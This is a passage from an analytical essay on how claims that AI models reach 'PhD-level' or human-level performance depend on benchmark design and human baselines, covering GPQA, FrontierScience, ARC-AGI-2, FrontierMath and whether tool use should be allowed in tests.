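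GPQA covers biology, physics and chemistry, so nobody can answer all of it within their own field. *USA* and *Sanity Checks* both report the expert score as a single number, although it combines the scores of biologists, physicists and chemists who answered different questions. Diamond has 93 questions in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology, according to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), a study of models that reason at length. A chemist who got 65% of the chemistry questions and 34% of the others right would score about 49% on the set. With the same accuracy inside and outside their fields, a physicist would score about 47% and a biologist about 37%. These estimates are rough, and they probably overstate how well people would do outside their fields, because Diamond leaves out the questions that most non-experts could answer.

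GPT-4o, which OpenAI released two months before the July meeting, scored 50.6% on Diamond, about what the best-placed single scientist would get. So the standard in the Level 2 sentence could be 34% for a person outside their field, about 50% for one scientist answering questions in all three sciences alone, or at least 65% for a team of specialists. OpenAI's next comparison used the team standard, or something close to it.

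### OpenAI's comparison of September 2024

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 was the first model to beat experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond and that the company recruited the experts itself, but it doesn't give their score. A news article excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts the experts' score at just under 70%. The model scores below are percentages of correct answers when each model answers each question once.

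| Field | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5 | 89.4 | 92.8 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2 | 59.9 | 64.7 |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| All | 198 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |

o1 beat the experts' overall average because of its physics score, which was far above that average. Its chemistry and biology scores were below it. If Diamond had 86 questions in biology and 19 in physics, o1's total would be about 69%, roughly equal to the experts' average. The chemistry score doesn't prove that o1 was worse than a chemist at chemistry, because the chemistry questions may be harder for people too, and OpenAI didn't publish the experts' scores by field. But the announcement's claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" is about an average over an arbitrary mixture of three sciences.

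The announcement also leaves out how many experts took part, whether they answered only questions in their own field, how long they had and what they could consult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a later standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. OpenAI's text gives only the qualification. Without knowing what resources the experts had, readers can't tell whether they worked without tools, as the Level 2 sentence requires.

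The result also depends on which experts one uses. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* gives an expert accuracy of 81.3% on Diamond, and o1 scored below that. This is probably the score of the original validators, and it overstates their ability because a question was included only if they agreed with the official answer. (It is below 100% presumably because an expert who first answered wrongly and then accepted the official answer also counted as agreeing.) OpenAI's recruits answered questions that had already been selected, so their 70% is the better estimate of what an expert can do. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models independently, reports the larger benchmark's 65% and 34% as scores on Diamond. There are thus three published expert scores for the same 198 questions, and o1 beat two of them.

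Some critics doubt that the questions test problem-solving at all. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that they test the retrieval of information, at a level that existing search engines can't reach. If outsiders fail because they lack specialized knowledge, a model that has read the specialized literature can succeed without reasoning any better. The scores by field suggest that this is partly right. OpenAI attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o mainly to training it to reason at length, which shouldn't help much with questions of pure recall. In biology, o1 scored only about 8 points higher than GPT-4o, as one would expect if most of those questions depend on knowing a fact. In physics it scored 33 points higher, so those questions evidently do reward working through the steps. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found the same pattern across reasoning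 models, with large benefits in physics and weaker results in biology and chemistry.

This comparison is the closest thing to published evidence for Altman's remark, less than three weeks later, that OpenAI had "clearly" reached Level 2. The announcement makes a narrower claim and doesn't mention the levels. It says that o1 is better at some problems that a person with a doctorate should be able to solve, but not necessarily "more capable than a PhD in all respects."

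### What a score of 96% can no longer show

Two years later, the best models miss only a few of the questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on GPQA Diamond of 96.0% for Astra and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models. Artificial Analysis ran the test itself and got 96.3% and 96.1% for Astra at two thinking-time settings. LLM Reference's *GPQA* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, at 96.4%, based on an October run by Epoch AI.

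A score of 96.0% means about eight wrong answers out of 198. Even if all eight were in chemistry, Astra would have answered 91% of the chemistry questions correctly, so its lead over OpenAI's experts no longer depends on physics. Eight wrong answers in biology, which has far fewer questions, would lower the score there to 58%, but that is unlikely. If the Level 2 sentence means answering GPQA questions as well as specialists do, current systems meet it by a wide margin.

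A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences mean nothing. On GPQA, the practical maximum is below 100% because some questions are unreliable. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of correct and deliberately flawed solutions, reports an expert review of the Diamond questions that marked seven as unreliable because the reviewers disagreed with the question writers. That leaves 191 questions, or 96.5%, which is almost exactly where the best models have stopped, so the test can measure little further progress. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5 to 10% of the questions may be invalid and that the ceiling is around 95%.

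Several models now score above 95%, but their higher scores don't necessarily reflect greater scientific knowledge. A model can match the official answer to a bad question by luck. The answer may also have been in its training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2023.

A saturated test can't rank the leading models. Argon's lead over the score OpenAI reports for Astra amounts to less than one question, and the scores in OpenAI's table span about seven. A saturated test also can't track further progress, because a model with twice the knowledge of chemistry would get the same score. Vals AI, another independent evaluator, has moved GPQA to its archive.

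A near-perfect score is also weak evidence of what else a model can do in science. OpenAI's table includes results for Terminal-Bench Science, whose tasks an agent carries out on a computer's command line. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on GPQA (94.6% to 93.7%) but far lower on the command-line tasks (22.4% to 52.6%). Two chemists who both got nearly full marks in their final exams could differ just as much in the laboratory.

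### "PhD-level" as a description of AI

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman used the doctorate to describe the model as a whole. The BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he told journalists GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 had felt like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 was the first model that felt like "a PhD-level expert". At the launch event, he called it a legitimate PhD-level expert "in anything, any area you need", as quoted in PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*.

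The comparison with school and college works because students there spend much of their time answering questions that their teachers can already answer. That stops at the doctorate, which is also when people specialize most, so no person has ever fit the description "PhD-level expert in anything". Altman's phrase combines the depth of one doctorate with the breadth of several hundred, and it omits the reservation that OpenAI had attached to o1 eleven months earlier.

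PJ Hagerty, who promotes AI to developers for IBM, rejected the claim that GPT-5 talks like a PhD-level expert. "It does not," he said in IBM's *GPT-5 wants to be your coder, tutor and thought partner*, though he praised the model's usefulness to businesses. Tangermann's *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called talk of PhD-level intelligence "nonsense" at a conference in September 2025, when asked what still stood in the way of AGI. Hassabis accepted that models had some abilities at that level, but said they fell short of it in others and could still get high-school mathematics or simple counting wrong.

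Both men work for companies that compete with OpenAI, and Altman was selling a product, so none of the three is neutral. But Hassabis's argument doesn't depend on who makes it. People infer a lot from a doctorate. Someone who can derive a result in quantum chemistry can also count the letters in a word, and patients and employers rely on such inferences without thinking about them. These inferences fail for a model because its abilities can be very uneven.

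The best defence of the phrase is that it describes only the ability to answer questions. A "PhD-level" model is then one that correctly answers questions that normally take someone with a doctorate, just as a chess program can play at grandmaster level without a grandmaster's other abilities. This usage is sensible, and models have met this standard on GPQA since o1. OpenAI also qualified its claim this way in 2024. The defence suits the Level 2 sentence quite well, since "basic problem-solving tasks" are a modest part of what people with doctorates do. It is much weaker for Altman's version, because users expect an expert not only to answer exam questions but also to notice when they have asked the wrong question.

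### Exam questions and research

FrontierScience can be used to compare how well one model does the two kinds of work. Its Olympiad part has 100 public questions by former medallists and coaches from international science competitions, each with a short answer such as a number or a formula. Its Research part has 60 public tasks by working scientists. Each task represents a problem that might come up in a research project, and Wang and colleagues intended it to take a researcher at least three to five hours. A second model grades the work against a list of points drawn up by the scientist who wrote the task, and 7 points out of 10 count as success.

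GPT-5.2 was the best model overall when OpenAI published the benchmark in December 2025.

| Test | What the model has to produce | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | One choice out of four | 92% |
| FrontierScience, Olympiad | A short answer | 77% |
| FrontierScience, Research | A worked solution to part of a research problem | 25% |

The same model thus looks very good or mediocre depending on the kind of question, though all three tests carry labels such as "PhD-level" or "expert-level". Some of the drop from 77% to 25% comes from how the tests are scored and built. A solution that earns 6 points out of 10 counts as a failure, so a model could understand most of every problem and still score zero. The scientists also discarded or rewrote tasks that OpenAI's own models handled well, which lowers those models' scores on both parts.

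Wang and colleagues didn't collect a human score to compare with the 25%, and they point out that doing so would take specialists in each narrow topic. A polymer chemist might do well on the task about a new conducting polymer and fail the one about waves in a magnetized plasma. A randomly chosen scientist with a doctorate might score well below 25%. The result shows that the research tasks are much harder for the model than the exam questions, but not that the model is worse than people at the research tasks.

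The Research tasks also leave out a large part of research, because someone has already chosen the problem, stated it clearly and decided what a good answer contains. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed most of this help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full access to the web. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

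The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaints about the engineering. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to deal with a bug in the agent software, extend a deadline and ask the agents to make the writing readable. Nine of the eleven coauthors who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so the agents did better than most of these experts expected. The agents' initial hypotheses were also similar to the original authors'.

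The agents failed at deciding what to do with the hypotheses. One set aside 42 hours for exploring approaches and settled on one after 5. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". The agents could also send their drafts to an AI reviewer built into the set-up, which never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until little was left to object to, but kept the same basic design. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

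Doctoral training is supposed to correct these habits. A good supervisor tells a student that three failed attempts don't prove anything, or that the experiment needs starting again, and after a few years the student can judge this without asking. GPQA doesn't test any of this, because the test-taker knows that one of the four answers to each question is right.

Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own solutions in mind. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave similar results, but the team hasn't yet reported results for newer models such as Claude Opus 5. The standard was also high, since the original authors had worked for months and NeurIPS rejects many papers by people with doctorates. The agents clearly did worse than the original authors, but it is harder to say whether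 they did worse than an ordinary doctorate holder would have, because nobody gave such a person the same question and the same six days.

AI-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere. A system from Sakana wrote three papers that were submitted to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. A system from Intology got a paper into a major language conference with some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues put little weight on such cases because a company can submit many papers and mention only the successes. They also cite an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt.

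Mathematics is the strongest evidence that the gap between exams and research is closing, at least where a proof can settle the matter. For more than a decade, the best proven result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI says in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the model then helped lower it to 186. A student who proved that would have an excellent thesis. But the problem was already famous and a smaller bound was clearly better, so Astra didn't have to work out what was worth proving.

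## How human performance is measured

To get a human baseline from a reference group, someone has to recruit members of the group, give them the tasks and record their results. OpenAI gave almost none of these details for the human score behind its claim that o1 beat experts with doctorates, and such gaps are common. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations and drew up a checklist for better ones. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the faults the review documented: samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models tested on different questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty.

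Psychologists have worked on how to measure human performance for a century. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) adapt their methods for people who build AI, partly in response to claims that models had overtaken humans. Some of the human scores behind SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, were reported without the number of people tested or how much their scores varied. In one study, the claim that a program beat humans at classifying images was based on testing one person.

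### Making a human baseline

The other measurement choices depend on whom the baseline should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many useful abilities only develop fully in adulthood and with schooling. Meredith Ringel Morris co-wrote both this Google DeepMind paper and "Levels of AGI", but its standard is much lower than the skilled adults baseline in the "Levels of AGI" table. For the Level 2 sentence, the population would be people with doctorates, presumably each working in their own field. A system could be far better at organic chemistry than the adults in Burnell's sample and far worse than an organic chemist, so "human-level" would not fairly describe either result without naming the comparison group.

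Researchers often recruit whoever is available. Romero and colleagues complain that AI research relies even more than psychology on people who are "easy to get", such as graduate students, collaborators and online crowd workers. Cowley and colleagues would exclude members of the research team, since someone who wrote the questions already knows the answers. Question writers can also end up being tested by accident, as when Epoch AI had to drop a question from a mathematics competition because its author was competing.

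Screening keeps out people who aren't trying. For crowd-working websites, Cowley and colleagues recommend attention checks, a few easy questions with clear answers, and a minimum record of acceptable past work. But removing people for doing badly on the test itself would automatically raise the baseline, so designers have to set the screening rule before anyone sees the scores.

People also get tired and bored, which models don't. A small pilot can show whether participants understand the task, whether it wears them out and whether the pay is fair. Some designers also help participants prepare. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, compared with 24 specialists who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its developers paid each specialist to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. This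 makes the humans harder to beat, but it seems fair, since models have already been trained on most of the literature.

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, which is what a test records, and competence, which is what the person or machine is capable of. The way a task is presented can make performance differ from competence. A person who has to remember a long set of rules may fail because of the demand on memory, while a model with the rules in its input does not have that problem. Identical instructions would not remove this difference, and Cowley and colleagues suggest limiting how much participants have to remember.

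The conditions also determine what the comparison measures. TasteVal gave people and models the same computing budget, the same time and the same AI model to write code, but didn't let people use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The difference in scores should therefore come mostly from judgment. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, the human participants could use Anthropic's coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent they were compared with also ran on Opus 4.8. Their scores therefore compare a person using the model with the model alone, and don't measure unaided human skill.

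Developers should at least publish how many people took part and how widely their scores varied, for example with a standard deviation or a 95% confidence interval. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends that they describe any differences between the test people took and the one the AI took. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and offer some other comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports by three leading developers against this standard and found that many of the recommended details were included inconsistently and a few not at all.

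### An invented example

Suppose that a large population of experts averages 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 12, and that their scores follow a normal distribution. These numbers are invented. The score at a given percentile is then

score = 60 + 12z

where z is 0 for the 50th percentile, about 1.28 for the 90th and about 2.33 for the 99th. A system that scores 78 is at about the 93rd percentile.

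| Standard | Score needed | System with 78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 60 | Passes |
| 90th percentile | 75 | Passes |
| 99th percentile | 88 | Fails |
| Best of 2 experts, on average | 67 | Passes |
| Best of 10 experts, on average | 78 | About equal |
| Best of 100 experts, on average | 90 | Fails |

The last three rows matter because some benchmarks use the best human as their standard. TasteVal had at least two people attempt each task and took the better result. This is a lower bar than "the best human attempt" suggests, because the better of two experts is only at about the 71st percentile on average. The bar also rises when there is budget to recruit more people, even if nobody gets better at the task. Burnell and colleagues prefer percentiles to the maximum because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

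Nobody knows the population's true mean, so it has to be estimated from a sample. With ten experts, the standard error of the mean is 12 ÷ √10, or about 3.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 51 to 69. That is precise enough to show that the system beats the average expert, but not whether it reaches the 90th percentile, because only one or two of the ten experts are likely to score near that level. Even assuming a normal distribution and using all ten scores to estimate its shape, the standard error at the 90th percentile is about 5 points, and the system scores only about 3 points above that percentile. Reducing that error to 1 point would take around 260 experts.

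The need for large samples is a serious problem for ladders such as the one by Morris and colleagues, whose higher levels are set at the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. The higher the percentile, the more people must be tested to locate it. OpenAI's Level 2 sentence can be tested with fewer people, at least if "as well as" means as well as the average doctorate holder.

### Sixty or a hundred percent on ARC-AGI-2

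ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The puzzles don't require specialized knowledge. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported two human scores. The average was 60%, but a "human panel" got 100%, because each task had been solved by at least two people.

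The panel's 100% score comes from the way the foundation chose the tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that a candidate task entered the benchmark only if at least two people solved some part of it within their first two attempts. The panel would therefore have scored 100% however good or bad its members were, even if no single person came close to that score.

Pooling flatters people even without such a rule. Suppose that each of ten people has a 60% chance of solving any task, independently of the others. The chance that at least two succeed is

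1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 99.8%

so a panel of quite ordinary solvers looks almost perfect. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the figure, but not by much on the older ARC puzzles. In *H-ARC* (2024), at least one of about ten online participants solved 98.8% of the tasks, with three attempts each. More people or more attempts would have pushed this higher still.

The panel score shows that the tasks are solvable, which is what the foundation wanted to know, but it is a poor measure of how well people do. The average score is a better measure, though there are several averages.

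| Human score | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the tasks used to rank AI systems |
| 60% | The average in ARC Prize's launch announcement |
| 62% | All attempts in the sessions, including those at tasks later dropped |
| 66% | Attempted test grids, reported after the selection of tasks |
| 75% | Attempts, averaged by task |
| 100% | Tasks with at least two successful solvers |

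The lowest estimate is from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a LessWrong post. In the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for its leaderboard, about 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who tried the average task solved it. The post suggests that the 75% figure is so high because it includes the easier training tasks. By the post's last update, Google's Gemini Deep Think had scored 85%, well above every average in the table and well below the panel's score.

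The post also argues that some very hard tasks got into the benchmark by luck. If only one person in nine could solve a task, two or more of nine testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. Other tasks may have more than one reasonable answer, so solvers have to guess which one the designer meant, and poor human scores on these tasks reflect the ambiguity more than people's ability. ARC Prize acknowledges that some tasks are ambiguous and gives both people and AI two attempts for that reason.

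Another weakness is that the payments encouraged people to look for easy tasks rather than persist with hard ones. The foundation tested 407 people in 90-minute sessions, paying them $115 to $150 to attend and $5 for each task solved. Someone trying to earn as much as possible in that time would skip hard tasks quickly and look for easier ones. Chollet and colleagues counted any task a person viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so a task skipped after ten seconds counted as a failure. The average would probably have been higher with a fixed set of tasks and no time limit.

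The choice of human score can reverse a comparison between benchmarks. ARC Prize's launch table lists panel scores of 98% on the original ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which would make the new puzzles slightly easier for people. But the 98% was one person's score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that two people tested the original private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and that at least one of them solved each task. The average scores in the launch table are 64% and 60%, which suggests that the new puzzles are slightly harder, as Chollet and colleagues intended.

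### Teams against a model on FrontierMath

Experts are harder to recruit than members of the public, and pooling them is also difficult because they know different things. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems, which range from advanced undergraduate work to research. In 2025 the organization held a competition at MIT to measure how well people do on it. About forty strong undergraduates and specialists took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares the teams with o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI reasoning model that was then the best on the benchmark.

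The model solved 22% of the problems, more than the average team, which solved 19%. But if "humans" means all eight teams together, the model did worse, because 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team.

Neither the average team score nor the pooled score is very informative on its own. The model beat the average team by less than one problem, and Epoch AI calls the two roughly equal. Teams generally solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, and the most successful did better than the model. No team had specialists in all four advanced areas (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory), so the average understates what a fully staffed team could do. Pooling the teams' results fixes this, but it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI estimates that the right human score is between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the model's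 score.

A fairer comparison would have given the model eight attempts too. Extra attempts help because a model doesn't fail on the same problems every time. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a test on the hardest problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each of two runs, and eight different problems (17%) across both. Even with eight attempts each, the comparison would be uneven, because eight runs of one model are less varied than eight teams of different people.

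Time is harder to equalize. The teams had less than 12 minutes per problem, or about 50 minutes of one person's time if they divided the problems up. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so the time limit hardly affected it. Epoch AI thinks people would have done substantially better with more time, citing work on machine learning tasks where people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off. The competition shows how mathematicians perform in an afternoon, but a company deciding whom to hire, or whether to hire at all, would want to know how they perform over a longer period, such as a week.

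The scoring may have lowered the human result as well. To encourage teams to try a range of problems, the organizers gave two points for an advanced problem and one for a general problem, with a bonus for each area in which a team solved something. They then reported the human result as the share of problems solved, without the weights or bonuses. A team that skipped an easy problem to work on a hard one could raise its competition score but lower the human baseline.

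Epoch AI also tried to extend the result to the full benchmark, which has proportionally fewer research-level problems. Reweighting the competition scores by difficulty raised the average team to about 30% and the pooled teams to 52%. Epoch AI suggested 30–50% as the most informative human baseline but doubted its own adjustment, with good reason. The same method predicts about 37% for o4-mini-medium, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, probably because the competition's easier problems were easier than those of the same grade elsewhere. Comparing the adjusted 30% for people with the measured 19% for the model would suggest that people were clearly ahead, even though the model had matched or beaten the average team on the problems both tried.

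The benchmark also contained errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected and 12 removed. If the competition problems were typical, nine or ten of the 23 contained errors, though not every error would have changed the correct answer. The model's lead was less than one problem, so a single wrong answer in the key could have decided whether it beat the average team.

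This uncertainty doesn't affect the current comparison. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the corrected version, Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the three lower tiers and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest. OpenAI reports a Tier 4 score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. Writing for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that later in September 2026 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. AI systems therefore now score 100% on that tier if their results are pooled the way Epoch AI pooled the teams' results. The human competition didn't include any Tier 4 problems, but on the lower tiers the best models score far above even the adjusted 52%. Mathematicians with a month for each problem might do as well as the models, but nobody has tested that.

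### Whether a poor baseline is better than none

Good human baselines are expensive. ARC-AGI-2 needed only members of the public, but basic pay for its 515 sessions still came to at least $59,000. Specialists cost more, and a narrow research topic may have only a few dozen suitable people, most of them busy. Many developers of tests for AI agents therefore collect no human scores.

AppSci-Bench is an attempt to do better with limited resources. Two people who hadn't written the tasks attempted each one, with a soft limit of four hours. The agent did worse than the stronger person on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either of them. Neither side was consistently ahead, and tasks that were hard for people tended to be hard for the agent (the correlation was about 0.81). These results show that the tasks are possible but difficult for people, and that the agent is neither hopeless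 nor far beyond human ability. Without the two people, a reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant a weak agent or an unreasonable task.

The objection to small human baselines is that people quote the score and forget how it was measured, whereas with no human score they would have nothing to compare AI systems against. Testing two experts from the invented population above would give an average with a standard error of 8.5 points, which is too large to support a claim that a system has just reached human level. The 98% on ARC-AGI-1 was one person's score, and it appeared in a results table beside the scores of AI systems even though the foundation disclosed very little about that person.

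A sensible compromise is to match the quality of the baseline to the size of the gap between the model and people. Forty people in one afternoon were too few to separate o4-mini-medium from the average team, but they are plenty to separate a model that solves 87% of the problems. But announcements that a system has reached a level tend to come when it has only just caught up with people, which is when a small, quick baseline is least reliable.

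Romero and colleagues propose a different way to save money, by reusing tests that people have already taken. They start with public results from school exams and reasoning tests and have a language model estimate how the whole world's population would do on each question, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. If a share p of the world would answer correctly, the question's difficulty is

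L = −log_B(p)

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and a question for one in a thousand is at level 3. The levels have nothing to do with OpenAI's, but they would put many benchmarks on one human scale without new testing.

The researchers checked the method by predicting a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version made only small errors. They couldn't check the worldwide estimates this way because no test has ever sampled the whole world's population. The method is also least helpful for the Level 2 sentence, because school exams provide plenty of data on fifteen-year-olds' abilities but very little on how a chemist with a doctorate would handle a hard chemistry question.

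## The tool-free condition and the arguments about it

The Level 2 sentence describes a person without tools and doesn't specify whether the AI may use them. Quartz later also applied the condition to the human, who has a doctorate "but no access to tools". ForkLog later put the words "without access to any tools" at the end of a sentence about what the neural network must do, so they seem to apply to the network. That would be a harder test for the AI than the one Bloomberg described.

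### Four comparisons

The person and the AI can each work with or without tools, so there are four ways to compare them.

| Human | AI | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | No tools | How do the two compare on what they know and can work out alone? |
| No tools | Tools | Is the equipped system better than a person who has only their memory? |
| Tools | No tools | Can the model alone match a professional in normal working conditions? |
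| Tools | Tools | Which would do the job better in practice? |

Let H₀ and H₁ be the person's scores without and with tools, and A₀ and A₁ the AI's. If tools never lower a score, a model that matches an equipped person without any tools of its own passes all four tests, because

A₁ ≥ A₀ ≥ H₁ ≥ H₀

Comparing a model with a person when neither has tools can give a different result from comparing them when both do. Suppose a chemist scores 50 without tools and 80 with them, while one model scores 60 and 70 and another scores 40 and 85. The first model beats the chemist when neither has tools, and the second does when both have them, so either could be called "as good as a chemist", depending on the conditions. Tools can also lower a score, for instance when a search turns up a wrong answer, so a tester can't always infer one result from another.

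Read literally, the Level 2 sentence allows the easiest test for an AI to pass, which compares an AI with tools to a person without them (A₁ ≥ H₀). This reading is very generous, because even a pocket calculator beats nearly anyone who does long division in their head. Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 of their scale, which means they don't count it as AI.

### What counts as a tool

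Anything outside the person or model that helps with the task counts as a tool here, which covers several very different kinds of help. Paper stores intermediate results. A calculator carries out operations that its user has chosen. A search engine supplies other people's knowledge, and sometimes the finished answer. With a code interpreter, a model can try a million numbers instead of finding an argument. External memory, such as a file of notes that the harness loads at the start of each session, carries information from one day to the next. Another agent can take over the whole problem, in which case most of the credit for the score belongs to the helper. (Expert surveys that ask about "unaided machines" seem to exclude only help from people.)

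Whether a tool spoils a test depends on what the test is meant to measure. A calculator ruins a test of arithmetic but hardly matters in one on economic theory. GPQA doesn't ban search engines but uses questions chosen so that a search wouldn't answer them. Banning help from other agents raises a different problem, because knowing when to ask for help is a skill. Morris and colleagues want an AGI benchmark to test for that skill, which a system can't show if it has nobody to ask.

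It's also unclear what counts as outside an AI. Burnell and colleagues expect that separating a model from its other components will become increasingly impractical, since developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be too closely integrated. They would test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools, and give people and AI the same access to external tools. So if the developer built a calculator into the system, the person may have to manage without one, but if the tester adds the same calculator, the person should get one too. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems has an awkward consequence: a model's apparent intelligence depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

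### Memorized text and written reasoning

Even a model with no search engine has been trained on an enormous amount of text. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, retain a good deal of that text, some of it word for word. Taking away reference books therefore handicaps a chemist more than it does the model. She can no longer look up a constant in her handbook, while the model may still be able to reproduce the page.

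This doesn't make the model's memory a tool, since the chemist also learned from books and may use what she remembers in an exam. But it would be unfair if the model had memorized the test itself. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, propose a battery of tests for human-level AI and warn that companies sometimes train models on material very similar to a test. They recommend rewording the questions or asking similar but different ones. These changes may lower the score of a model that memorized the answers, but should have little effect on one that learned chemistry.

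The knowledge stored in a model's weights is also unreliable. A chemist with a handbook has far fewer facts available, but she can trust them. In one test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a model has to answer short factual questions without search and make up answers less than 5% of the time. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any points for avoiding made-up facts.

A chain of thought is harder to classify. Most people would want paper to work out 2,405 × 61, one of the problems in the same battery. A model can write that 2,405 × 60 is 144,300, then add 2,405 to get 146,705, using each written step to produce the next. If paper is a tool for the person, this text seems to be one for the model. But it would be odd to ban it, because that would exclude o1 and later reasoning models from a level called "Reasoners".

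A chain of thought can hold far more than a person's inner speech. People can keep only a few items in mind at once, while a model can write thousands of words and still use all of them. This difference remains even if one counts a chain of thought as the model's thinking, on the grounds that people also talk themselves through problems silently. It is probably fairest to give the person a pen and paper, which costs almost nothing and removes much of the difference, although a strict reading of "any tools" would rule this out.

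### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a person's surroundings can play an active part in thinking, a position they call active externalism. They reject the view that the mind stops at the skin and skull.

Gertler, a philosopher who criticizes this view, divides the argument for it into a claim about processing and a more contentious claim about beliefs. The first is that if someone always carries a calculator and uses it consistently, it may be part of the system that does her thinking. The second rests on an invented character, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook what other people would remember. Otto and a woman called Inga both want to visit a museum. Inga remembers the address, and Otto looks it up. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was at that address even before she thought about it. Clark and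 Chalmers argue that the same is true of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They add, as quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*, that "it just happens that this information lies beyond the skin".

"The Extended Mind" doesn't count everything a person consults as part of the mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there. None of this is true of a library book he has never opened. A file of notes that an AI system wrote itself, and that its harness loads in every session, is quite like Otto's notebook, while a web search is more like the library. On this view, a tool-free test that removed the notes would take away part of the system, but one that removed the search engine would only take away a source of information. Similarly, if a chemist has worked with one annotated handbook for twenty years, an exam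 that bars it might take away part of her mind in this sense.

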